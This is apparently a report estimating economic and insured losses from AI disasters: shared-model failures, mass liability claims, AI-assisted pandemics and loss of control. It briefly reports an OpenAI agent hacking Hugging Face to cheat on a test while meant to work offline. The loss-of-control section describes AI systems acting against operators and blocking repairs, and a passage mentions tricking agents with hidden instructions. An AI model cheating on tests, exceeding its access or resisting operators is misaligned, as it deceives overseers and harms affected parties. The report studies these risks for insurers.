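| 1. Media, regulatory and protected information | The way a developer built the AI breaks the law | Authors sued Anthropic over pirated books |
| 2. Output generation failure | AI gives bad information to a person, who acts on it | Deloitte refunded part of the fee for a report with invented citations |
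| 3. Automated decision failure | AI makes a harmful decision itself | An OpenAI agent hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test |
| 4. AI physical perils | An AI decision injures people or damages property | A jury awarded $243 million against Tesla after a fatal crash |
| 5. Adversarial exploitation | Criminals attack with AI, or trick an AI system | A deepfake video call cost the engineering firm Arup about $25.6 million |
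| 6. Supply chain and dependency failure | A shared model fails, or someone corrupts or withdraws it | The US government forced Fable 5 offline |

The fifth family includes AI-assisted attacks on software, and the sixth covers shared models. Laux and colleagues consider the sixth among the most systemic because a failure could affect every user of a model at once. Most of the other examples involve one or a few companies, but similar errors by a widely used model could cause many such losses together.

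The case for treating AI as a single point of failure is now stronger than the case against, at least for outages. But a business that uses a model heavily would not necessarily stop without it. A law firm whose lawyers use AI to summarise documents could go back to reading them, while a retailer that has replaced its customer service staff with AI agents would have nobody to answer the phones. Many companies keep backup models, but these would help less if everyone switched on the same day and the backup's developer ran short of computing power.

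Insurers have little information about which of their customers could cope if a shared AI system failed. Laux and colleagues note that a scan from outside can show that a company uses Claude, but not what the company uses it for. Insurers may still be taking on more of this risk, since competition has led some to extend cover for income lost when a supplier's systems fail, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality*. Investors have so far taken on very little of this risk. The only new cyber catastrophe bond of 2026 up to mid-July, from the reinsurer Hannover Re, provides $35 million of protection against major cloud outages.

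### Losses that nobody has modelled

In July 2026, Trout and colleagues called for modellers to start building formal AI catastrophe scenarios, with probabilities and estimates of the maximum loss. CyberCube's six families describe what could go wrong but don't include catastrophe loss estimates. Gallagher Re has warned that AI model failures could cause losses across many policies, and Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* says that existing models were not designed for the risks insurers now face.

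No published model appears to estimate the insured loss from a long outage at a leading AI developer, or from a corrupted AI system that gives thousands of companies bad answers. The loss from a corrupted system would be especially hard to model, because the claims would fall on many kinds of insurance and depend on how courts assigned blame. There is also no estimate for failures that arise when large numbers of AI agents from different companies interact. Trout and colleagues think no more than fifty people in the world study such failures full-time.

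The United States produces about $30 trillion of goods and services a year, or $82 billion a day. The table shows roughly how much output it would lose if the failure of a shared AI system reduced production by a given percentage.

| Fall in US output during the outage | 1 day, $ billion | 10 days, $ billion | 30 days, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 8 | 25 |
| 5% | 4 | 41 | 123 |
| 20% | 16 | 164 | 493 |

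These figures are upper limits on the direct loss, because businesses would catch up on some of the work afterwards. They leave out other countries, lawsuits and any lasting loss of confidence. An outage of a day or two would probably cost no more than a large hurricane, even if the economy depended heavily on the system. The direct loss could reach hundreds of billions of dollars only if the outage lasted for weeks and companies could not switch to another model or go back to working without one.

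## Loss estimates for AI-enabled pandemics, mass liability and loss of control

Among the disasters that AI could help cause, a pandemic has the largest published loss estimate. Lloyd's (2024) and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimate that a new pandemic would cost $13.6 trillion in lost output over five years, almost four times their figure for an attack on the payments system. They based the pandemic estimate on natural outbreaks and left out the value of the lives lost, which for COVID-19 probably exceeded the lost output. Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for mass lawsuits over a faulty AI model, or for an AI system that escapes its operators' control.

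### The Lloyd's pandemic scenario

Lloyd's measured the loss as GDP at risk, the five-year shortfall in output it also used for the payments scenario. The mildest of its three versions costs $7.3 trillion, or 1.1% of world output over the period, and the most extreme costs $41.7 trillion, or 6.4%. The $13.6 trillion figure is the average of the three, weighted by their probabilities. It is much closer to the bottom of the range than the top, so Lloyd's must think the milder versions are far more likely.

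Lloyd's also gives an expected loss of $396 billion, which implies about a 2.9% chance of a pandemic. Lloyd's describes this as the chance over the next five years, so the expected loss would be about $80 billion a year.

Lockdowns and travel restrictions cause much of the damage in the scenario, partly because transport accounts for more than 10% of world GDP. The model also includes broken supply chains, cautious consumers and extra government spending on health care.

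Lloyd's drew on past pandemics, COVID-19 data and expert judgement. Its central figure is close to the output the world lost to COVID-19, so the scenario in effect describes a second COVID-19. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2022) estimates that lost output at nearly $14 trillion by 2024.

The Lloyd's figures are a rough stand-in for losses from a pandemic that someone starts on purpose. They don't account for the possibility that a deliberate outbreak might die out early, or that it could involve a disease much deadlier than COVID-19. They also leave out the possibility that people might stay at home for longer if they feared another attack, as many avoided flying after September 11.

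AI could raise the expected loss by making pandemics more likely, even if it didn't make them more severe. If it added one percentage point to the chance of a pandemic over five years, the expected loss would rise by $136 billion. But there is no agreed estimate of how much AI raises that chance.

### Whether AI makes a deliberate pandemic more likely

Experts mostly agree that AI raises the risk of a pandemic, but disagree about how much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI systems now match or outperform experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to making biological weapons. Making one also takes materials and laboratory work, however, and the report describes substantial uncertainty about AI's effect on the overall risk. Leading developers have added stronger safeguards to some recent models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices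 make such weapons.

Experiments on this question are hard to run and quickly go out of date. In a 2025 laboratory trial, access to AI did not help novices. One explanation was that they lacked the practical skill that comes only with experience. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models released in 2026 give more accurate advice, so the trial's result is weak evidence about what AI can do now.

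Concern is greater in the most recent assessments. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, published in November 2026, cites a consensus among international experts that AI is reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to giving a probability. It surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts thought 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if current practice continued. With practical safety measures, they thought only five did, one of which was weapons and cyberattacks.

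The survey is less useful to insurers than it seems, because it puts weapons and cyberattacks in one category and so gives no separate odds for a pandemic. It defines a catastrophic outcome as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The second threshold is much lower. Hurricane Katrina passed it in today's prices, while a million deaths would cost about $14 trillion by the US government's usual method. An expert who expected one very expensive cyberattack could therefore have given the same answer as one who expected a pandemic.

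### What COVID-19 cost, including the deaths

In October 2020, the Harvard economists Cutler and Summers (2020) estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States more than $16 trillion, or about 90% of a year's GDP. Their *Appendix to “The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus”* sets out the calculation. Lost output made up less than half of the total. They put the loss from deaths at $4.4 trillion, assuming that 625,000 people would die and valuing each life at $7 million.

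The think tank IFP's *Weighing the Cost of the Pandemic* (2022) repeated the exercise eighteen months later with better data. The table compares the two.

| Cost to the United States | Cutler and Summers, 2020, $ trillion | IFP, 2022, $ trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Lost output | 7.6 | 1.3 to 2.4 |
| Early deaths | 4.4 | 3.3 to 6.5 |
| Lasting illness | 2.6 | 0.8 to 2.9 |
| Mental illness | 1.6 | 2.3 to 6.3 |
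| Lost schooling | Not counted | 0.8 to 1.7 |
| Relief programmes | Not counted | 1.0 to 1.9 |
| Total | About 16 | About 10 to 22 |

IFP's central estimate was also about $16 trillion, largely by coincidence. The economy recovered much faster than forecasters in the summer of 2020 had expected, but more people died and more suffered from anxiety and depression. IFP's figure for the cost of the relief programmes is much smaller than the $4.6 trillion that Congress approved because it includes only the goods and services the government used up and the economic harm done by the extra taxes. Most of the rest was a transfer from future taxpayers to people alive at the time.

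In IFP's version, lost output is only 11 to 14% of the total. *The Inclusive Cost of Pandemic Influenza Risk* has a similar split. It puts the expected cost of pandemic influenza at $570 billion a year, of which $80 billion is lost income and $490 billion is the value of lives lost. An estimate based on GDP alone, like Lloyd's, can therefore leave out most of the harm.

*The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card* (Viscusi, 2023) valued worldwide COVID-19 deaths up to the start of 2023 at $29.4 trillion. A pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 that reduced output as much as the Lloyd's scenario would therefore cost about $43 trillion. This figure excludes lost schooling, which Glennerster and colleagues estimate will cost pupils more than $10 trillion in future wages. It also excludes lasting illness, whose burden *Economic burden of long COVID* (Bansal, 2025) puts at an average of $1 trillion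 a year.

Glennerster and colleagues estimate that future pandemics of all sizes will cost the world an expected total of more than $700 billion a year, counting deaths and lost schooling as well as lost output. They did not estimate how much AI might add.

### How deaths become dollars

Most of these trillions are the value economists place on deaths, not money that anyone would have to pay. Economists calculate it using the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount a large group of people would pay for a small reduction in risk expected to save one of them. Governments use this value to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths.

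Suppose that each of the 100,000 people in a city faces a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying from polluted water this year, and that each would pay $142 to eliminate that risk. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $14.2 million. This figure measures what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not what they would accept in exchange for their own life or the life of someone they know.

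The example uses the current official US value of a statistical life, from the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The department raises the figure as prices and incomes rise, and it went from $9.1 million for 2012 to $13.2 million for 2023. At a round $13 million per life, 100,000 deaths are valued at $1.3 trillion. At the current $14.2 million, they are valued at $1.42 trillion, which is more than the total capital of US property-casualty insurers.

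Other official values differ a good deal. *Modeling the potential economic benefits of an oral SARS-CoV-2 vaccine* uses the US health department's range for 2021 of $5.4 million to $17.5 million, with a central value of $11.5 million.

The method used to value deaths matters even more. Silva, Goosby and Reid (2023), in *Assessing the impact of one million COVID-19 deaths in America*, estimated the loss from those deaths at $3.57 trillion, using a measure based on national income growth. The Department of Transportation's 2022 value of a statistical life would have given $12.5 trillion. The result also depends on where people die, because people in richer countries can pay more to avoid risk. The United States had 17% of the world's COVID-19 deaths but 43% of their cost in Viscusi's estimate.

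#### What a court would award

In a wrongful-death case, a court decides how much the party at fault owes the victim's family. Damages usually cover the income the victim would have provided, medical and funeral costs, and the loss of a parent's or partner's company. A jury may add punitive damages if the defendant behaved especially badly. Awards vary so much with the victim's earnings, the state's law and the jury that the United States has no official figure for a typical one.

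The federal fund for victims of the September 11 attacks offers a rough guide, since families who accepted its money gave up the right to sue the airlines. It paid the families of those who died an average of just over $2 million, or about $3.5 million in 2025 prices. At that rate, 100,000 deaths would cost $350 billion, a quarter of the estimate based on the current value of a statistical life.

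Juries sometimes award far more. Laux and colleagues' list of AI losses includes the $243 million that a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay after a crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system. The crash killed one person and seriously injured another. Punitive damages made up $200 million of the award.

| Basis | Value per death, $ million | 100,000 deaths, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| September 11 fund, average award in 2025 prices | 3.5 | 350 |
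| US health department, low value for 2021 | 5.4 | 540 |
| Cutler and Summers, 2020 | 7 | 700 |
| Round figure, close to the official value for 2023 | 13 | 1,300 |
| US Department of Transportation, current value | 14.2 | 1,420 |
| US health department, high value for 2021 | 17.5 | 1,750 |
| The Tesla verdict, if every death cost as much | 243 | 24,300 |

The last row equals about ten months of American output, more than any defendant could pay. A company's assets and insurance would run out long before the families received what juries might award.

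The families would also need a defendant who could pay. A person who started a pandemic would probably have little money, so the families would have to prove that an AI developer or another company was partly to blame. If they failed, they would receive no damages for 100,000 deaths that an economist would value at $1.42 trillion. Finding a defendant would be easier if a commercial AI system had killed people by its own errors, because the obvious one would be the company that sold or used it.

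### One faulty model and thousands of claims

Most AI errors cause far smaller losses than a death does. An Air Canada chatbot gave a customer a false refund policy, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay the customer 812 Canadian dollars, or about $600. Total losses would be larger if the fault lay in a model that thousands of companies used.

Suppose 10,000 companies have built customer service agents on the same model, and its developer releases a new version that misreads refund rules. Each company's agent makes a $600 mistake with each of 1,000 customers before anyone notices. The customers then have ten million claims worth $6 billion, all resulting from one error by the developer.

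Most of the claims would fall on the 10,000 companies, because the customers dealt with them and not with the developer. The companies could recover little. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other developers offer similar terms, according to Allen. A company that had paid $50,000 in fees would get back at most $50,000 of its $600,000 loss. (Developers do protect customers against copyright claims, which they treat separately.)

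Kevin Kalinich, who works on AI and other intangible risks at the broker Aon, thinks insurers should worry more about this kind of event than about any single large loss. He said in 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million if one company's AI agent went wrong (Tom's Hardware, *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*). He said insurers could not afford a mistake by an AI provider "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses" (quoted in Allen).

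Whether he is right depends on how large each loss is. The table multiplies it out, before any policy limits.

| Average loss per company | 1,000 companies, $ billion | 10,000 companies, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| $600,000, as in the refund example | 0.6 | 6 |
| $5 million | 5 | 50 |
| $50 million | 50 | 500 |
| $400 million | 400 | 4,000 |

Ten thousand losses of $5 million would total $50 billion, slightly less than insurers paid for Hurricane Ian. Insurers could therefore bear thousands of losses of this size at once if the losses were spread widely among them. A thousand losses of $400 million would equal almost a third of US property-casualty capital, and ten thousand would exceed the capital of all the world's property-casualty insurers. Ten thousand losses that large are hard to imagine, since only large companies could lose $400 million to one faulty model.

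Kalinich's argument is more convincing about the limits of what insurers know. In July 2025, Kalinich (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that correlated AI risks are "difficult to price, underwrite, and reinsure using existing structures". An insurer can price 10,000 expected losses of $600,000 each, but it cannot set a sensible price if it doesn't know whether the average loss will be $600,000 or $50 million, or how many of its customers use the AI model.

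Laux and colleagues expect AI errors to produce claims under professional, general and directors' liability insurance as well as cyber insurance. An insurer that checks only its cyber business for dependence on a single AI model might therefore miss the same dependence among the doctors and accountants it covers.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise considered dependence on a few shared models the only truly new problem that AI poses for insurers. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, they compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions and found that insurers already offer some cover for many of the threats, including models that invent facts or become less accurate over time. The comparison relies on insurers' public descriptions of their products, and the contracts may cover less.

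#### AI settlements and verdicts so far

Modest claims can add up to a large liability. In the largest AI settlement so far, which a court approved in 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over copyright claims, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The total is three times the single loss that Kalinich thought insurers could absorb, but about 0.1% of US property-casualty capital.

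Other cases involve sums from the $600 that Air Canada owed to the $110 million that one plaintiff seeks from Google for defamation by its AI search summaries. Allen points out that the sums span six orders of magnitude, so an insurer has little basis for estimating the average claim it needs to set premiums. Families have also sued over the suicide of a teenager who had long conversations with a chatbot, and over an algorithm that they say led a health insurer to deny care wrongly.

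Allen cites a Wolfe Research estimate that American consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits against businesses in 2025, 140% more than the year before. Even if each cost $1 million, the total would be $800 million. Most concern separate errors by separate companies. No single faulty model has yet produced thousands of claims against the businesses that use it, so the argument about accumulation remains untested.

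The nearest precedent outside AI is asbestos, which thousands of companies used in their products before the courts held them responsible for the illnesses it caused. Asbestos claims have cost American insurers roughly $100 billion over several decades. An AI model could reach as many companies within weeks, but the lawsuits would still take years, and some would never start. Few people sue over $600 unless a lawyer can combine their claims in a class action, and many companies' terms of service forbid customers from joining one.

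Mass liability could cost from a few billion dollars to several hundred billion. The upper end would require a fault that killed or injured many people, or did tens of millions of dollars of damage at each of several thousand companies. For example, if a faulty medical model caused 20,000 deaths, awards of $3.5 million each would total $70 billion.

### Loss of control

An AI system is out of control when it acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Limited losses of control have already happened. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be working offline hacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test. The damage from an incident like this stops when the operators regain control. Such an incident costs about as much as a cyberattack of the same size, and insurers can estimate the loss in the same way.

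At the other extreme, some researchers fear that AI systems could permanently disempower or kill everyone. Other events would fall between these extremes. For example, an AI system could cause a long failure of power grids and keep people from repairing them.

There appears to be no published estimate of what a serious loss of control would cost. Trout and colleagues include it among "societal-scale risks", along with biological weapons and the collapse of critical infrastructure, but do not estimate its cost. Their warning that $100 billion of damage could lead to several trillion dollars of lost output applies to AI disasters in general. The 272 experts surveyed were asked only whether losses would pass a threshold. Kalinich told senators that if AI disrupted jobs, financial markets and liability claims together, insurers might face "unquantifiable aggregate exposures".

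A loss estimate has to start from a particular event and specify what breaks and for how long. People who take loss of control seriously find it hard to describe such an event. *Here Are Some AI Doomsday Scenarios* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, as writing in September 2026 that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". The article also quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who advises OpenAI on risk. He dismisses the worst cases as "sci-fi", and a modeller who agreed with him would have no reason to estimate the loss.

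The probability is no easier to estimate. The Lloyd's percentages imply that the world produces about $650 trillion of goods and services in five years, which is the most a disaster could cost over that period if only lost output counts. The expected loss would be $6.5 trillion if the chance of losing all of it were 1%, but $65 billion if the chance were 0.01%. Experts' estimates of the probability differ by at least that factor of 100, so the expected loss would depend mostly on whose guess the modeller used.

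Money also becomes a poor measure as the damage approaches the size of the economy. The cost of replacing a destroyed power station is a useful estimate of the loss while factories can build another at the usual price. If most factories had stopped, no amount of money would buy one quickly, and its old price would reflect little of the harm caused by losing it. Estimates of GDP at risk have the same weakness, because they usually assume that output will return to the forecast.

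The value of a statistical life fails even earlier, because it measures what people would pay to avoid a small risk, and economists cannot simply scale it up for a large one. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic*, a COVID-19 study, adjusts it for yearly risks of death approaching 1%. At $14.2 million a life, removing a 1% risk would be worth $142,000 to each person, more than most could pay. Multiplying the same value by all 340 million Americans gives about $4,800 trillion, or 160 years of the country's output, which nobody could use to set a premium or a reserve.

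The bonds and shares that insurers own would also be worth little if the economy stopped producing income. If everyone died, there would be nobody left to compensate. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against human extinction, but they think insurance for smaller disasters with similar causes could help prevent it. An insurer that would have to pay for a limited loss of control would have a reason to check a developer's safeguards beforehand.

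## How much of an AI loss would fall on insurers

If a cyberattack or a pandemic cost the world trillions of dollars, insurers would probably pay about 0.5% of the loss. For a wave of lawsuits over a faulty AI model, a reasonable middle estimate of their share is 20%. The lawsuits could therefore cost insurers more than a cyberattack or pandemic that did greater damage to the economy.

### Lost output and insurance claims

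Lloyd's estimates that an attack on the payments system would reduce output by $3.5 trillion over five years, which is 2.7 times the capital of US property-casualty insurers. Most of that loss would fall on people with no claim against anyone, and insurers would have to pay only what their contracts promise, so the attack would not necessarily bankrupt them.

Suppose a cyberattack stops a factory for a month. The table shows who loses output and what the factory's insurer pays.

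| Cost | Lost output, $ million | Insurer pays, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| The factory's own production | 10 | 3 |
| Its suppliers' production | 6 | 0 |
| Sales at shops where its workers spend less | 4 | 0 |
| Repairing the factory's computers | 0 | 1 |
| Settling customers' lawsuits | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 5 |

The insurer's payments equal a quarter of the lost output, but only $3 million of that money compensates for lost output. The rest goes to repairs, which count as production in GDP, and to a settlement, which moves money from one party to another. A loss in GDP is therefore only a rough guide to insurance claims, even for someone who knows exactly which policies people hold.

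The share of an AI loss that would fall on insurers depends on who has a legal claim, whether they or the party at fault have insurance, whether an exclusion applies, and how much the policy will pay.

### Who has a claim

A business can insure its own losses, such as income lost when its systems fail, and claim without showing that anyone was at fault. People without such a policy have to find somebody who is legally responsible, and after a pandemic there may be nobody to sue. Workers who lose shifts and shops that lose customers usually can't recover their losses, because American courts generally reject negligence claims for purely financial losses when the two sides have no contract.

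Liability law also differs between countries. From December 9, 2026, the European Union's revised product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product, so people it injures do not have to prove that its maker was negligent. The rules do not cover a company's lost income. British law mostly does not treat AI as a product, according to Allen, so an injured person there has to prove negligence. A faulty medical model could therefore cost insurers more per patient in Germany than in Britain.

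Most claims would fall on the businesses that use a model, because developers' contracts limit the developers' liability. Allen notes that developers promise to protect customers against copyright claims, but that this promise does not cover deaths, discrimination or fraud.

A claimant who wins a case may still not be paid. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) calls a company "judgment-proof" if it has too few assets to pay what it might owe.

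### Who has insurance

Few businesses have cyber insurance. Swiss Re estimates that it covers only 5 to 10% of the smallest businesses and 10 to 20% of other small and medium-sized ones, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance at a Crossroads*. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* puts worldwide cyber insurance premiums at $16.4 billion in 2026. About two-thirds of that comes from North America and only 10% from the Asia-Pacific region, but Lloyd's expects Asia-Pacific and China to suffer about 30% of the lost output in the payments scenario.

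Estimates of the share of global cyber losses covered by insurance range from 1% to 10%. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026) gives 1%. Claudia Strametz of Munich Re told Asia Insurance Post that insurers cover less than 5% of cyber risks and possibly as little as 1%. Insurance Business' *Cyber's great contradiction* cites a study that found about 90% of losses were uninsured.

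The lower estimates are more plausible if cyber losses include everything that businesses and individuals lose. Currat and colleagues cite totals from around $1 trillion to more than $10 trillion a year. Even if insurers spent all of this year's premiums on claims, they would pay only 1.6% of the lowest of these totals. The 10% estimate is probably based on a narrower definition of a loss.

Companies with cyber insurance can usually rely on it after an ordinary incident. A Geneva Association summary reports that 92% of the potential losses customers reported to insurers were covered by their policies. For one group of companies, payouts averaged nearly 70% of the cost of an incident. The insured share of cyber losses worldwide is low mainly because many businesses have no policy.

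### Exclusions

Insurers often exclude losses that could affect too many policies at once. Cyber policies commonly exclude war and attacks by governments. Lloyd's *Cyber attack* explains that its market keeps cyber war out of standalone cyber policies so that insurers can price it separately. If a hostile government used AI to attack a payments system, insurers could refuse many of the claims, provided they could prove who was responsible. The war exclusion probably wouldn't apply to an AI system that had escaped its operators, because the system would not be a government.

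Cyber policies also commonly exclude failures of power grids, telephone networks and other infrastructure. Depending on the wording, this exclusion might also apply to a payments system. Ordinary property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. An AI system that caused a long blackout or damaged a nuclear plant could therefore do enormous harm but lead to relatively few claims.

Insurers can also limit what they pay for widespread losses without excluding them. Lloyd's gives the example of Chubb, which applies special limits and makes customers bear more of the cost when one cyber event hits many companies.

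#### The new AI exclusions

Since January 1, 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for generative AI to their general liability policies. These policies cover businesses that injure people, damage property or defame someone. The Insurance Services Office, a Verisk subsidiary that writes standard policy wording, drafted the exclusion. Trout and colleagues point out that its definition of generative AI is broad enough to include agents that take actions as well as systems that only write text. In July 2026 the office confirmed that it was drafting separate exclusions for agents.

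More than 60 insurers asked state regulators to approve AI exclusions in 2026. Allen reports that regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a customer slipped on a wet floor and alleged that AI had scheduled the cleaners, the insurer could try to refuse the claim.

Insurers do not always use the exclusions that regulators approve. AIG obtained approval for AI exclusions but said it had no current plans to use them. In September, *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) described a divided market with no clear standard. Some British insurers have instead begun to cover AI explicitly in their main commercial policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

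The exclusions would reduce insurers' losses most in a wave of liability claims. They would matter much less in a pandemic, because few business policies would pay anyway, or in a cyberattack, because cyber policies cover most of the insured loss. If thieves used AI to steal data, a general liability insurer might argue that a lawsuit over the theft "arose out of" AI. But EconoFact notes that it can be hard to establish whether AI was involved. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions.

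Trout and colleagues want insurers to exclude losses that begin with a failure at the developer of a shared model, at least until insurers can price them. This exclusion would remove most of the cover for the failure of a shared AI system. It would also be hard to apply, because without good technical records an insurer often can't tell whether the model was faulty or the customer had set it up badly.

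### Silent cover

Trout and colleagues report that, in March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from silent cover, meaning cover under policies that do not mention AI. They place most of it in cyber, general liability, directors' liability and technology companies' professional liability policies. Their lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance and benefits when businesses and insurers worry about silent cover. The total exposure is also unknown, so we can't convert the percentage into dollars.

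A table from the Geneva Association, which Allen reproduces, makes the gap in insurance cover for AI risks look wider than it is. The table pairs 14 AI risks with eight kinds of corporate insurance, and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, 9 as limited and only 13 as available. But a business needs only one suitable policy for each risk. If a faulty AI product injures someone, general liability insurance may pay, and it hardly matters that the company's crime insurance would not.

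Whether silent cover pays out can depend on the meaning of one term in the policy. A cyber policy may cover a loss only if someone gained "unauthorized access" to a computer system, and Leung and colleagues ask whether tricking an AI agent with hidden instructions counts. Allen describes a similar problem with policies that cover the actions of a "user". If a policy defines a user as an employee or contractor, the insurer might not have to pay for damage done by the company's own AI agent.

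A court ruling could suddenly make silent cover much more expensive for insurers. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 clinics that use AI to read scans, and each year 100 of them face a $1 million claim because the AI missed something. If courts hold the clinic responsible in 20 of those cases, the insurer pays $20 million a year. If an appeal court then rules that a doctor must check every scan, and clinics start to lose 80 of the 100 cases, the insurer owes $80 million a year on policies it priced for $20 million. The ruling may also affect claims from earlier years. A ruling that narrowed the new AI exclusions could have a similar effect.

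### Limits, and how much cover AI developers have

A company whose insurance covers an AI loss may still not have enough coverage. Swiss Re thinks some large companies may need to double their average cyber limits, according to Insurance Edge's *New Report From Swiss Re Looks at Cyber & AI* (2026).

How much an insurer owes also depends on how a court counts events. Suppose a company's policy has a limit of $10 million per event, and one faulty model update leads to 100 claims of $1 million each. The insurer owes $10 million if the court treats the update as one event, but could owe the full $100 million if the court counts 100 events, unless the policy also has an annual limit. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies should state whether similar errors from one cause count as a single loss.

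Frontier AI developers have little insurance compared with what they might owe. The best public figure is still from October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon, though Semafor notes that accounts of the amount differed. A $300 million policy is a fifth the size of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement and would pay 0.3% of a $100 billion liability from a disaster.

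Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, which is a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive may pass some of the risk to reinsurers, but the developer still pays for the rest of its losses. Businesses that use AI can buy specialist AI policies, with maximum limits of $25 million to $50 million.

The table shows how these obstacles would affect four kinds of AI disaster.

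| | Software attack | Outage at an AI provider | Pandemic | Wave of liability claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a claim | Companies that insured their own losses, and people whose data attackers steal | Mainly companies that insured against a supplier's failure | Families with life insurance, and few businesses | People and companies harmed, usually if they can prove fault |
| Who has insurance | Many large companies, few small ones | As for a software attack, but not every policy covers AI suppliers | Many households, for deaths | Most established businesses, for general liability |
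| Main exclusions | War, government attacks and infrastructure | Infrastructure, and perhaps failures at model developers | Viruses, and income lost without physical damage | Generative AI |
| Effect of limits | Often too low for the largest losses | Waiting periods remove short outages | Life insurers pay a fixed sum | Small claims fit within them, mass deaths would not |

### Life insurance

Life insurers would have fewer ways to avoid paying. Their policies generally cover death from almost any cause, except suicide soon after purchase and, in some policies, war. An insurer would owe the same amount whether the policyholder died of an engineered virus or a heart attack, and the family would not have to prove anyone was at fault.

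How much life insurers pay after a catastrophe depends on who dies. American life insurers paid about $78 billion in death benefits in 2019, $90 billion in 2020 and $100 billion in 2021. The increases over 2019 add up to $34 billion, or about $40,000 for each of the roughly 800,000 Americans who died of COVID-19 in those two years. The amount per death is small because many of the victims were old and had little or no life insurance. The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, many of them well-paid workers, and cost life insurers $2.7 billion, or about $900,000 per death.

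Americans have a little over $20 trillion of life insurance, or about $60,000 per person. If a pandemic killed a million Americans of all ages and incomes, life insurers would owe about $60 billion. Ten million deaths would cost $600 billion, probably more than all the capital of American life insurers. They would not have to pay all of this from capital, because they already hold reserves against many of these policies and would save money on pensions they no longer had to pay.

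### What insurers have paid in the past

Insurers have covered the largest share of losses in disasters that damaged property in rich countries, and the smallest share in those that stopped business almost everywhere. The table compares past disasters with four hypothetical cyberattacks.

| Event | Economic loss, $ billion | Insured loss, $ billion | Insured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles fires, 2025 | 58 | 41 | 71% |
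| Hurricane Ian, 2022 | 96 | 54 | 56% |
| September 11 attacks, in today's money | 150 | 73 | 49% |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Tohoku earthquake, 2011 | 235 | 35 | 15% |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | 5.4 | 0.3 to 1.5 | 6 to 28% |
| Attack on a cloud provider (hypothetical) | 53 | 8.1 | 15% |
| Malware spread by email (hypothetical) | 85 to 193 | 10 to 27 | 12 to 14% |
| Attacks on a common operating system (hypothetical) | 28.7 | 2.1 | 7% |
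| COVID-19, excluding life insurance | 14,000 | 40 | 0.3% |
| Payments attack, once in 200 years (hypothetical) | 9,000 | 16 to 46 | 0.2 to 0.5% |

The cloud and operating system figures come from Lloyd's *Extreme cyber-attack could cost as much as Superstorm Sandy* (2017). They leave out indirect losses, such as customers who never return, so the true insured shares would be lower. The malware scenario is from a 2019 study that Insurance Journal summarised, in which policy limits ranged from $500,000 to $200 million. At the top of the scenario's range of losses, businesses would bear $166 billion themselves, according to Insurance Business' *Global ransomware attack could cost nearly $200 billion*.

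The last row is the roughest comparison because it sets the Lloyd's estimate for a once-in-200-years payments attack against the cyber models' estimates of an equally rare insured loss, which may be based on a different kind of attack. The result is consistent with Lloyd's statement when it published the scenario that the cyber insurance market was still "a small portion of the potential economic losses".

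Insurers covered a high share of the losses from the September 11 attacks and NotPetya, compared with other intangible or unfamiliar risks. In both cases, much of the cover was silent, meaning that policies neither explicitly included nor excluded the risk. Insurers excluded terrorism soon after the attacks, and since 2020 Lloyd's has required every policy to state whether it covers cyber losses. Many policies do not yet exclude AI, so an early AI disaster could produce more claims than a later one of the same size.

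### Insured shares for AI disasters

The estimates below give insurers' payments as a percentage of the economic loss, excluding the value of lost lives. They are judgements based on the evidence above, and the range for liability claims is the least certain.

| AI disaster | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on widely used software | 0.5% | 5% | 15% |
| Failure of a shared AI system | 1% | 7% | 20% |
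| Pandemic, including life insurance | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Wave of liability claims | 3% | 20% | 60% |
| Loss of control | 0.1% | 1% | 15% |

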